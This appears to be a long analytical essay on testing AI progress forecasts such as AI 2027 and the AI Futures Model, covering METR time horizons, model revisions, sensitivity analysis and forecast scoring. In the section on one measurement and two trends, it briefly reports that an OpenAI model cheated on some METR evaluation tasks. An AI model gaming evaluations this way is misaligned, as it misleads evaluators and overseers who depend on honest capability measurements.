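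The authors graded their own scenario more strictly than at least one outsider did, which counts against the suspicion that self-grading invites. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment written in autumn 2025, put reality about one month behind the scenario after roughly six months, or about 83% of the scenario's pace.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. The new figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the group had dropped its predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. The benchmark predictions included SWE-bench Verified, where AI had improved by only 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so dropping them probably raised the average. The group also began to score public and internal uplift separately. A scorecard that kept every prediction and marked which ones had come due since the last grading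 would make it easier to tell whether AI progress had sped up or the test had changed.

The August grading found more misses in the story's events. AI 2027 has the Chinese government bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The story also has its leading company well protected against criminal hackers and disloyal employees by then, and the group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was. The story was closer on the gap between the countries, which it put at about six months and the group later estimated at about seven.

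### What changed in April and August 2026

A forecaster may move a date because they learned something about AI, or because they changed the model, an input or the question. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median dates for an Automated Coder more than a year earlier, with Lifland's going from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update changed more of the model but moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

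| Update | Change | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| April | Time horizons for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New data |
| April | METR's new set of tasks | Changed measurement |
| April | Horizon's doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Input, based on both of the above |
| April | 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder cut from three years to one (Kokotajlo) | Judgement |
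| August | Coding uplift and revenue added as ways to set the date | Changed method |
| August | Higher estimates of AI's research taste | Input, based on an unpublished evaluation |
| August | Time needed to train each new AI now simulated | Changed model; slower takeoff |
| August | Dates now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI | Changed question |

The shorter doubling time was probably the most important change in April. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a constant rate, reaching three work-years of 2,000 hours each takes about 69 months with a doubling time of 5.5 months and 50 months with a doubling time of 4. Lowering the requirement to one work-year saves only another six months. The real model has a superexponential curve, so its figures differ, but the doubling time probably matters more there too.

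Much of the case for a shorter doubling time came from METR's new tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that they cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the AI models had not changed. The new measurements are probably better because they use more tasks. Still, a forecaster who counts both the steeper line and the new AI models as signs of faster progress is counting a correction to past estimates as one of those signs.

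Kokotajlo's lower requirement is harder to assess. He lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, which is a response to evidence but not a measurement. Such changes also make a forecast harder to test. If AI reaches a three-year horizon and still can't replace a company's programmers, that will be evidence against both his old figure and his new one. Both figures will also have been too high if AI replaces the programmers with a six-month horizon, but his predicted date may still look accurate.

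Some of the August changes pushed the AI Futures Project's dates in opposite directions, so the small overall shift doesn't mean that little else changed. The old code had assumed that today's progress was what people would achieve without AI. The group removed this assumption because it was increasingly false and would have made the forecast too early. The forecasts are also now conditional on nobody slowing AI down, which should make dates earlier for any forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown.

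Kokotajlo also used the grading as evidence for his own forecast. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace implies an Automated Coder in mid-2027, so he set his date one month earlier than the model's. He was right to give the grading little weight, because it measures time horizons, uplift and revenue, which the model's three methods already use.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's output was too confident. With his inputs, the model produced a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. His caution seems reasonable for a model with so many untested parts, but it also means his forecast will take a long time to test, because it leaves a 40% chance that there will be no Automated Coder by January 2030.

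### One measurement and two trends

Even a good measurement can fail to distinguish between two forecasts. METR's figures of January 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. Suppose one forecaster expects the horizon to double every four months and another every seven. For June 2026, seven months later, they predict:

320 minutes × 2^(7/4) = about 18 hours

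320 minutes × 2^(7/7) = about 11 hours

In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model cheated on some tasks, and its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. One method gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. The others gave 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR did not consider these figures robust.

| Horizon in June 2026 | Doubling time since November 2025 |
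|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end of the interval) | No growth |
| 11.3 hours | 6.5 months |
| 40 hours (high end of the interval) | 2.4 months |
| 71 hours | 1.9 months |
| 270 hours | 1.2 months |

The 11.3-hour figure is almost exactly what the second forecaster predicted, but it is very weak evidence for the slower trend. If the interval is a 95% interval and the errors are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the result is only about 1.4 times as likely under the slower trend as under the faster one. Someone who initially thought the two trends equally likely should now give the slower one a probability of about 59%. The 71-hour figure would favour the faster trend. Which trend the result favours therefore depends more on how METR treats cheating than on the difference between the forecasts.

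The starting point is uncertain too. In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, lowering recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a secondary source that uses METR's data file as it stood on 6 October, gives about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. From this starting point, the predictions for June fall to 16.5 hours on the faster trend and 9.8 hours on the slower one. Across the interval, the faster trend gives 9 to 35 hours and the slower one 5 to 21.

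The choice of AI model and success rate can also change the answer. METR's data file puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, which is above both trends. Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4 in three months, which suggests a doubling time of a little over two months. On the same tasks, the 80% horizon grew from about 49 minutes to 70, a factor of 1.4, which suggests a doubling time of almost six months. A line fitted to many models is more reliable than a comparison of two, but errors that affect all the recent models would still distort it.

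Waiting for the trends to separate would help more if METR could reliably measure longer horizons. With errors as large as those for GPT-5.6 Sol, a single measurement would identify the right trend about 85% of the time once the predictions differed by a factor of three. That takes about 15 months, until February 2027, when the predictions starting from 320 minutes would be about 72 and 24 hours. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it could report only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

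This ceiling also affects the next test of AI 2027. A typical run of the old model that matches the story's pace reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's tasks can probably show that this prediction failed if the real figure is only a few hours, but they can't confirm it if the figure is anywhere near 120 hours.

Newer measurements don't yet solve the problem. When Metavert checked METR's results page in October, the last update listed was still 8 May. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may delay measurements or skip some releases because its capacity is limited. Other researchers have estimated a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026, but on tasks that it must do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored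 at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The usual curve no longer fitted well, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks to get a rough figure. That figure can't replace METR's horizon, because METR lets the AI reason and use tools.

### Equations for conditions nobody has seen

If AI 2027 had been right about every benchmark and company valuation so far, that would be good evidence about trends while people still do most of the research, but little evidence about what happens after AI takes over that work.

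In Kwa's model, automating a fraction *f* of research tasks multiplies human labour on each remaining task by 1 / (1 − *f*). Suppose the speed of software research equals this factor raised to some power, and two forecasters disagree about the power:

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Research speed, power of 0.2 | Research speed, power of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
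| 99% | 2.5 | 16 |

When 20% of tasks are automated, the two forecasters' predictions of research speed differ by only about 9%. METR's estimate of the doubling time changed by more than that when METR changed its tasks. When 99% are automated, one forecaster expects research to go more than six times as fast as the other does, but data from the early period can't settle that disagreement.

Davidson's model has the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises the model's original forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In Crox's central scenario, AI's help barely changes the overall pace of progress in 2026 and 2027. The pace rises sharply only in 2028, when AI automates more than 80% of research. A forecaster who expects no takeoff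 would also predict steady progress until then, so seeing steady progress in 2026 and 2027 would not help us choose between the two forecasts.

The AI Futures Project's August revision shows how little past events constrain a model's takeoff forecast. Before the revision, the project's model let AI benefit from new algorithms without waiting for a new system to be trained. Adding that training time slowed the forecast takeoff. No measurement from 2025 or 2026 had exposed the omission, which the forecasters noticed while studying policies for a different scenario. They suspect that their equations omit other such delays.

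Hausfather and colleagues could test climate models over decades in which forcing grew at roughly the rate most projections had assumed. AI forecasters want to extend their models to a period in which AI replaces the researchers, a much larger change in conditions. They could test parts of the takeoff earlier by measuring how much research taste improves with effective compute, or how quickly a company turns a new algorithm into a better AI. Such tests would make the equations more or less plausible, but forecasters could not test how the parts work together until automation was well advanced.

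### Sceptics' forecasts

Forecasts of slow progress fail tests too. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Cotra's model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as typical forecasts now predict, largely because of the model's low figure for algorithms. Another group of researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict that time horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a later paper by the same researchers, puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, though the near-perfect scores make this estimate very uncertain.

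Forecasters can also be too optimistic about one measure and too pessimistic about another. In a survey of predictions for 2025, respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half. Whether they seem too bullish or too cautious therefore depends on which measure is tested.

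Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group overestimated benchmark progress but shouldn't change their views much as a result. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. According to Epoch AI, this doubt is a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company whose founders expect a slower transition. High scores in 2026 therefore count against experts who predicted low ones, but they don't refute someone who expected high scores and doubts that they lead to automated research. To test that view, forecasters would have to measure how much AI speeds up research.

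## Making assumptions explicit and open to audit

Forecasters can't yet test most of a takeoff model against events, but they can make its mistakes easier to find. Some ways of doing this, such as listing every input in one table, take an afternoon, while others need outsiders with time and a reason to examine the model. The evidence that these practices work comes mostly from single cases and from other fields.

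### Recording inputs, changes and adjustments

A parameter record is one table of every input, with its value, range and source, and a mark for whether it comes from data or judgement. A few rows for the AI Futures Model, using Lifland's settings of December 2025, might look like this:

| Input | Value or range | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | 5.5 months | METR's trend, set slower than its recent pace | Data and judgement |
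| Horizon that an Automated Coder needs | About 125 work-years | Lifland's own estimate | Judgement |
| Difficulty of each doubling relative to the last | 0.92 | Lifland's intuitions, compared with past data | Mostly judgement |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | 2 to 201 times today's | The forecasters' estimates | Judgement |

A record like this puts related numbers side by side, so it would have helped expose the conflicting doubling times that titotal found in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. But it can't include an assumption that nobody noticed, so it would have left out the old model's assumption that research never gets harder.

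Marking which inputs are judgements matters because readers may otherwise mistake a guess for a measured trend. In June 2025 one critic complained that the AI 2027 forecast had looked like a plain extrapolation even though many of its inputs were chosen by intuition. Lifland agreed that the write-up didn't make this prominent, and that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He hesitated to add a disclaimer, fearing that some readers would then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. Marking each input separately avoids this problem by showing readers which numbers to doubt without labelling the whole forecast a guess.

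A finer scale would also separate a good measurement from a poor one. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes a Dutch-backed system called NUSAP, which attaches five things to a number: the value, its unit, its spread, experts' assessment of its reliability, and its "pedigree". Reviewers score pedigree on five-point scales, using criteria such as how closely the evidence matches the quantity, whether it comes from a large sample or crude speculation, and whether anyone has compared it with independent measurements. Lifland's 125 work-years would score near the bottom on all of these. METR's current horizon would score much higher, though its tasks only partly match real work.

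Assumptions can be recorded for narrative scenarios as well as for mathematical models. CFG, a European think tank, published how it built a set of AI scenarios for policymakers. It began with 25 parameters and kept nine that it considered fairly independent of one another, each with a checkable definition. For example, automated AI research means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Treating each parameter as true or false gives 512 possible futures, from which the team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which removes 128 combinations.

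Because CFG published its reasons, a reader can find mistakes in them. Its table defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but its explanation of one discarded combination describes a lead of at least a year. The team also excluded futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, but the settings it lists for this exclusion describe the opposite, failed safeguards. It excluded these futures because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because it thought safe outcomes were unlikely, so readers should not treat the remaining scenarios as a sample of likely futures.

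A change log lists what the forecasters changed, when they changed it, and how far each change moved the result. It helps readers separate new evidence from new methods, and it would have prevented the unannounced replacement of the AI 2027 model in June 2025. The AI Futures Model announcement includes dated notes of later edits, which is good practice. But in the note of 8 January 2026, the forecasters wrote only that they had fixed "an issue" with a figure, which moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder slightly later. Someone who had built on the earlier figure couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

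Forecasters should list each adjustment they make outside the model separately. The AI Futures Project gives each forecaster's final view beside the model's output, and Lifland published a supplement on the adjustments he considered. He moved his forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The announcement gives a single shift for both. If it gave a figure for each, a reader who expects plenty of data could remove only the adjustment for a shortage.

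Lifland defended the allowance for unknown mistakes by saying that he had also chosen a later date than the AI 2027 model's, which he now thinks was closer to right. However, he was comparing his date with his newer model, not with an actual event, so this isn't yet evidence that such adjustments make forecasts more accurate. On takeoff he adjusted the other way, raising the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo's listed considerations include private information that pushed him towards earlier dates, and no outsider can audit it.

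### Tests that need no new data

A model's correct output is known in advance for some settings. If AI gives no help, research uplift must be exactly 1, and if nobody adds labour or computing power, progress shouldn't speed up without a stated reason. Testing a model at these extremes takes little effort. So does running a backcast, which would have exposed the AI 2027 uplift bug. These tests miss equations that give sensible results at the extremes but wrong ones in between.

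Modellers can also switch off one part of a model and see how far the forecast date moves. The AI Futures Model has checkboxes for this in its advanced settings. A part that barely changes the date may not be worth the extra guesses it needs, and one that moves the date by years deserves closer inspection. The effect of removing one part can depend on which others are running, so it helps to switch off pairs as well.

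Kwa found a puzzle by moving one of the model's sliders. He understood from the description that the time horizon mattered only until the Automated Coder arrived. Yet when he made horizon doublings harder, the later stretch from Automated Coder to superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four. A surprising dependence like this can be the sign of a bug. One of the developers suspected a more innocent cause, which was that a later takeoff begins when computing power is growing more slowly. The developer tested this by delaying the Automated Coder in several ways:

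| Change to the default settings | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings get easier more slowly (factor of 0.99) | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Current doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Highest horizon requirement, factor of 0.95, doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

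The gaps are almost equal, so the slider had no effect of its own on takeoff. But the developer then realised that all of these changes also flatten the curve for automating coding tasks, which could slow takeoff too. The test therefore could not separate the two remaining explanations.

Economic theory supplies another check. If a company divides its computing power optimally between experiments and running AI coders, moving a little from one use to the other shouldn't change the pace of progress. The AI Futures Model fixes the shares in advance. A developer proposed plotting whether they pass this test and expected that they wouldn't. Failing it would not necessarily be an error, since real companies may also divide their computing power badly, but the plot would show readers that the forecast assumes a less than optimal split.

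A program can also solve the right equations incorrectly. Epoch AI warns of such errors in GATE and asks users to report them by email. It sensibly advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result jumps, but this check will probably miss wrong answers that look reasonable. A jump can also be real if the model contains a threshold, and an error can produce no jump if it is about the same size at neighbouring settings. Solving the same case with smaller time steps, or by a different method, would help to distinguish errors from real features of the model. The AI Futures Model needs such a test too, because its developers have to trade off time resolution against the speed of the website, and its graphs of very fast takeoffs already look a little like chains of straight lines.

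### Why varying one input at a time can mislead

In July 2026 Kwa (2026) published a calculation small enough to show how inputs interact. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa asked how much more research each person was getting done, assuming that AI helped only with coding and that the new code was as good as the old. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on coding, *M* is the increase in code, and *g* is the speed-up per hour of coding, then:

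uplift = [*βg*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* / uplift^(*σ* − 1)

Here *σ* measures how easily extra code can replace other research work. When *σ* is 1, the equations reduce to uplift = *M*^*β*, which is √8, or 2.83, if coding took half of people's time. Kwa found that *σ* hardly matters, since the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for values of *σ* between 0.5 and 2.

He explains that this result depends on a coincidence. *σ* has almost no effect when *M* is close to 7.4, as 8 happens to be. The table applies his equations to other values of *M*. He considers a rough estimate that AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same job, which would make the real increase about 4.4. An increase of 20 is hypothetical.

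| Increase in code (*M*) | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 2.23 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| 8 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.96 |

Someone who starts in the middle of this table and varies one input at a time sees only the middle row and the middle column. They would report that *σ* barely matters and that uplift lies between 2.1 and 4.5. In the full table, uplift reaches almost 6, and raising *σ* has opposite effects when *M* is 4.4 and when *M* is 8. When *M* is 20, raising *σ* from 0.5 to 2 increases uplift by more than three quarters.

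A global sensitivity analysis changes the inputs together and then divides the spread in the results among them. For each input it calculates:

share of variance = variance of the average result at each value of the input / total variance

If all nine cells are equally likely, *M* alone accounts for about 74% of the variance and *σ* alone for 8%. The other 18% comes from their interaction, which no one-at-a-time analysis can detect.

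The choice of which inputs to vary also matters. Kwa kept *β* at 0.5, roughly the middle of the answers people gave him, and wrote that a more thorough analysis should vary it. With *σ* at 1 and *M* at 8, a *β* of 0.3 gives an uplift of 1.9 and a *β* of 0.7 gives 4.3. The uplift therefore depends far more on *β* than on the input he tested most carefully.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviews highly cited papers and concludes that many failed to explore the possible combinations of inputs. It reports that one-at-a-time analysis, which varies one input while holding the others fixed, is common in many fields. It pictures the possible combinations as a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the largest sphere that fits inside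 the cube. That sphere fills about half the cube when there are three inputs, but only 0.25% when there are ten.

The geometry overstates the problem for models whose inputs simply add up. In those models, combining extreme values has no extra effect, so testing one input at a time is enough. Forecasting models for AI multiply inputs and feed results back into later steps, so interactions are likely. Saltelli and colleagues also report that running a global analysis usually uncovers errors in the model, because unusual combinations of inputs make programs crash or behave unexpectedly. This is specialists' experience and not a measured rate, but it is a good reason to run a global analysis.

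A global sensitivity analysis takes little extra work for forecasters who already use Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation has already varied all the inputs together, so plotting the resulting dates against each input counts as a simple global analysis. The AI Futures Model deliberately correlates some inputs, which makes it harder to tell how much of the variance comes from each. Its developers could still go beyond what one of them called its "basic sensitivity analysis". Epoch AI's website for Davidson's model has a similar gap. It includes a second simulation with more aggressive assumptions about computing requirements, but Epoch AI describes its own ranking of the inputs as a superficial sensitivity analysis.

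### Auditing the choice of question

Sensitivity analysis measures how a model responds to its inputs, which may differ from how the world responds. For a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, engineers built a safety model from 286 smaller ones. They assumed that between 0.02 and 1 millimetre of water a year would seep down through the rock. Scientists then found that chlorine of a form produced by atmospheric atomic bomb tests had reached the depth of the store, which implied a flow of about three metres a year. The model had treated the rock as uniform, but water was probably running through cracks. Varying the flow within its original range could not have revealed this.

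The 2012 paper by Saltelli and colleagues uses this case to argue for sensitivity auditing, which extends the analysis to the way people build and use a model. Its seven rules tell the auditor to:

- watch for mathematics that serves to impress or to support a conclusion already reached;
- hunt for unstated assumptions;
- check whether modellers have understated the uncertainty in their inputs to get a usable answer;
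- find the assumptions that matter most before critics do;
- make the work transparent enough for others to repeat;
- ask whether the model addresses the right problem;
- analyse all the uncertain assumptions together, with attention to the main question.

In their best example of searching for assumptions, auditors examined a Dutch government institute's calculation that overhead power lines might cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110. They found 35 assumptions, many of them unstated. Workshop participants, including experts from the institute, then ranked the assumptions by importance and scored their pedigree. The most important was that the lines' magnetic fields cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had told the institute to take for granted. The assumptions with the largest expected effect also had the weakest support, and the most troublesome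 were built into numbers borrowed from other fields.

AI forecasters borrow numbers in the same way. Anyone who puts METR's time horizon into a model also adopts METR's choice of tasks and of the people it timed on them. An auditor would ask how fast the horizon is doubling, but also what those tasks have in common with running a research project. They would also ask who chose the milestone and which outcomes it leaves out. If a model estimates when companies could automate coding, varying its inputs will not show that a law might stop them.

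The rule against impressive mathematics is especially relevant to scenarios that come with simulations. In 1988 the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane criticised an international research institute for pairing imaginary futures with elaborate equations that nobody could check and for feeding one unverified model into another. Two other researchers had warned a few years earlier that a model with many parameters can produce almost any behaviour after some "judicious fiddling". Lifland wrote that he had tried not to tune the AI 2027 inputs to his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent. Auditors can't know what a forecaster was thinking, but they can ask for the inputs before anyone sees the resulting date and compare them with inputs from someone who expects a different date.

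Auditing can undermine people's confidence in a model and change how they use it. When analysts listed 30 steps and assumptions in a model of the cost of a large nuclear accident, most of the stakeholders who saw the list rejected the model as a guide to policy. These cases don't show whether audited models make better predictions. An audit can also miss an assumption that everyone involved shares.

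### Paying for errors and using AI to find them

The AI Futures Project pays people who find mistakes in its work. In June 2025 it awarded titotal $500, mainly for pointing out an unrepresentative graph, a backwards argument about unreleased models and inconsistent RE-Bench dates. The award did not cover titotal's section on uplift, which later led the forecasters to the most serious bug. The forecasters first replied that the critique would not significantly move their median, but Lifland later added that it plausibly would.

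The $500 award was cheap for an error report that helped move the model's date by years. The case doesn't prove that bounties work, because titotal wrote the critique for other reasons, and nobody knows how many people looked for errors and gave up. Forecasters also pay for the faults they accept, and they are more likely to accept a coding slip than a challenge to the whole approach, so an outside judge would help with larger disputes.

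Open code lets a reviewer see what the program does. A second programmer who reimplements the model from the written equations alone can find places where the code differs from them. AI makes this second implementation much less work, provided the AI doesn't see the original code and copy its mistakes. The programmer or AI still needs a complete description of the model. When Kwa asked Claude to collect the AI Futures Model's equations from the website, the summary looked reasonable but left some terms undefined, probably because Claude couldn't read parts of the page.

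Kwa also relied on Claude for his July calculation, and wrote at the top that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had. The main results hold up. For instance, with *σ* at 2 and half of researchers' time spent on coding, his two equations combine into *g*² = 4*g* + 4, which gives the *g* of 4.83 and the uplift of 2.91 that he reports.

The appendix is less secure. It divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, because AI probably speeds up the first much more. With Kwa's settings, the value of the code is:

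value = 1 / [*α* / *q*₁ + (1 − *α*) / *q*₂]

Here *α* is the share of coding time that went to low-stakes code before AI, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the amounts of low-stakes and high-stakes code. Kwa assumes that researchers always divide their time optimally. In the extreme case where AI gives no speed-up and *α* is 0.9, spending 90% of the time on low-stakes code gives a value of 0.5, but spending 75% gives 0.625, so the assumed division is not optimal.

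The published uplift for this case, 2.33, appears to combine the formula for the best division of time with weights that don't fit it. Choosing weights that make 90% the best share gives about 2.76. Over the range of *α* that Kwa considers plausible, the estimates change from 2.33–2.66 to about 2.40–2.76, and they now rise rather than fall as the share of low-stakes code increases. Kwa's conclusion that uplift probably exceeds 2 still holds, but Claude's check missed an inconsistency that one simple test exposes.

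Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, thought the note drew too much from one measure. He argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6. Neither a person nor a machine checking the algebra would have raised this objection, because it depends on knowing what programmers do with AI.

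### Questions that events can answer

A forecast is easier to check if its author turns it into questions with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. "AI will speed up programming a lot" could become "a randomised trial published by the end of 2027 will find that AI at least doubles programmers' speed". The author then needs a scoring rule that rewards honesty. The Brier score is the most common:

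score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%, so exaggerating makes their score worse on average.

Forecasters can score a range of dates by asking whether the event will happen by each of several years. Halstead's 60% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 would score 0.36 and 0.04 if the Automated Coder arrived in 2032. Someone who had said 30% and 60% would score 0.09 and 0.16. But all four scores would come from one event, so they would be weak evidence of either person's skill. Questions about time horizons, uplift and revenue resolve sooner and provide more results.

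A conditional forecast also needs a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether its condition was met. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI. If no one has decided beforehand whether a two-week pause in one company's training run would violate that assumption, a forecaster could use such a pause to excuse a missed date.

Breaking a question into parts gives people more to check, but it doesn't always improve the answer. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported experiments with 280 people. Estimating the parts and multiplying them together improved accuracy when the quantity was very large and unfamiliar, but often made estimates of more ordinary quantities worse. Some inputs to AI forecasts, such as the computing power needed for a superhuman coder, are very large and unfamiliar. A date within the next few decades is less clearly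 so. The experiments also used facts that the researchers could look up, rather than future events.

Conditional trees are a more targeted way to divide a question. The forecaster starts with a distant outcome, then looks for nearer events that would change its probability. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a test in which interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) produced 75 questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 given each possible answer. On average, the tree questions that resolve in 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

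Informative here means that the forecasters expected the answer to change their minds. Only eight people judged the questions, so the factor of nine is uncertain, and the test couldn't show whether the answers would change their minds or make them more accurate. The result is still useful evidence about how to choose questions. Public forecasting sites tend to collect questions that attract attention, which can have little bearing on the outcome that matters.

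Forecasters can use probability theory to check their own trees, because today's forecast must equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone gives an Automated Coder by 2030 a 40% chance, and thinks AI revenue has a 30% chance of quadrupling this year. If quadrupling would raise the forecast to 54%, then anything less must lower it to 34%, because 0.3 × 54% + 0.7 × 34% = 40%. If the forecaster would instead move to 60% after quadrupling and stay at 40% otherwise, those numbers imply a forecast of 46% today, which is inconsistent with the stated 40%.

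Kokotajlo published a list of such signs in December 2025. Revenue growth of four times or more in 2026 would suggest earlier dates, and growth of two times or less would suggest later ones. He also wanted a reliable series of coding uplift measurements, and promised to revise the model's inputs, and perhaps its whole structure, when he had one. In August 2026 he and his colleagues added coding uplift to the model, though with rough estimates. Because he hadn't specified how far any of these signs would move his date, readers can check the direction of his changes but not their size.

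Better measurements would make such promises easier to keep. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether they could provide another estimate of uplift. Transcripts are much cheaper than a trial, but they show only the work that people chose to give to AI.

### How the AI Futures Model compares

The AI Futures Project already follows many of these practices, and does so more openly than most forecasters.

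| Practice | What the project does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input record | Publishes values and reasons | At launch, equations and variables were not in one place |
| Change log | Dates its corrections and explains large revisions | Some notes don't describe the error |
| Outside adjustments | Separates them from the model's output | Some rest on private information |
| Numerical tests | Random runs, switches and a basic sensitivity analysis | Little attention to interactions between inputs |
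| Outside checks | Pays for errors and answers critics at length | Structural criticism has come mostly after publication |
| Testable claims | Grades its predictions and lists signs to watch | No stated size for the promised changes |

Lifland considers the new model much better tested than the old one, so he reduced his allowance for unknown mistakes. That seems fair for simple bugs. But the training delay that the forecasters discovered in 2026 was missing from the model's structure, and more testing of the existing parts would probably not have revealed the omission.

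The model is still hard to understand despite its open sliders and long documentation, and this is the hardest weakness to fix. Kwa needed to talk with the developers to understand it. The website hid many of the equations in drop-down sections, and he couldn't find how the time horizon entered the calculation. The developers asked whether a large table of equations and another of symbols would help, and said that readers' preferences varied widely.

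Lifland's team pointed out that even after that conversation with the developers, Kwa's summary of the model left out the limits on how good research taste can become. These limits change how taste grows at very high levels. If a specialist can miss them, an ordinary user of the sliders has little chance of noticing them.

Forecasters could test their documentation by giving it to a few specialists who haven't seen the model, asking them to predict how the forecast date will move when one input changes, and then letting them run the model. A wrong prediction would mean either that the explanation was poor or that the specialist had good reason to find the result surprising, and both deserve another look.
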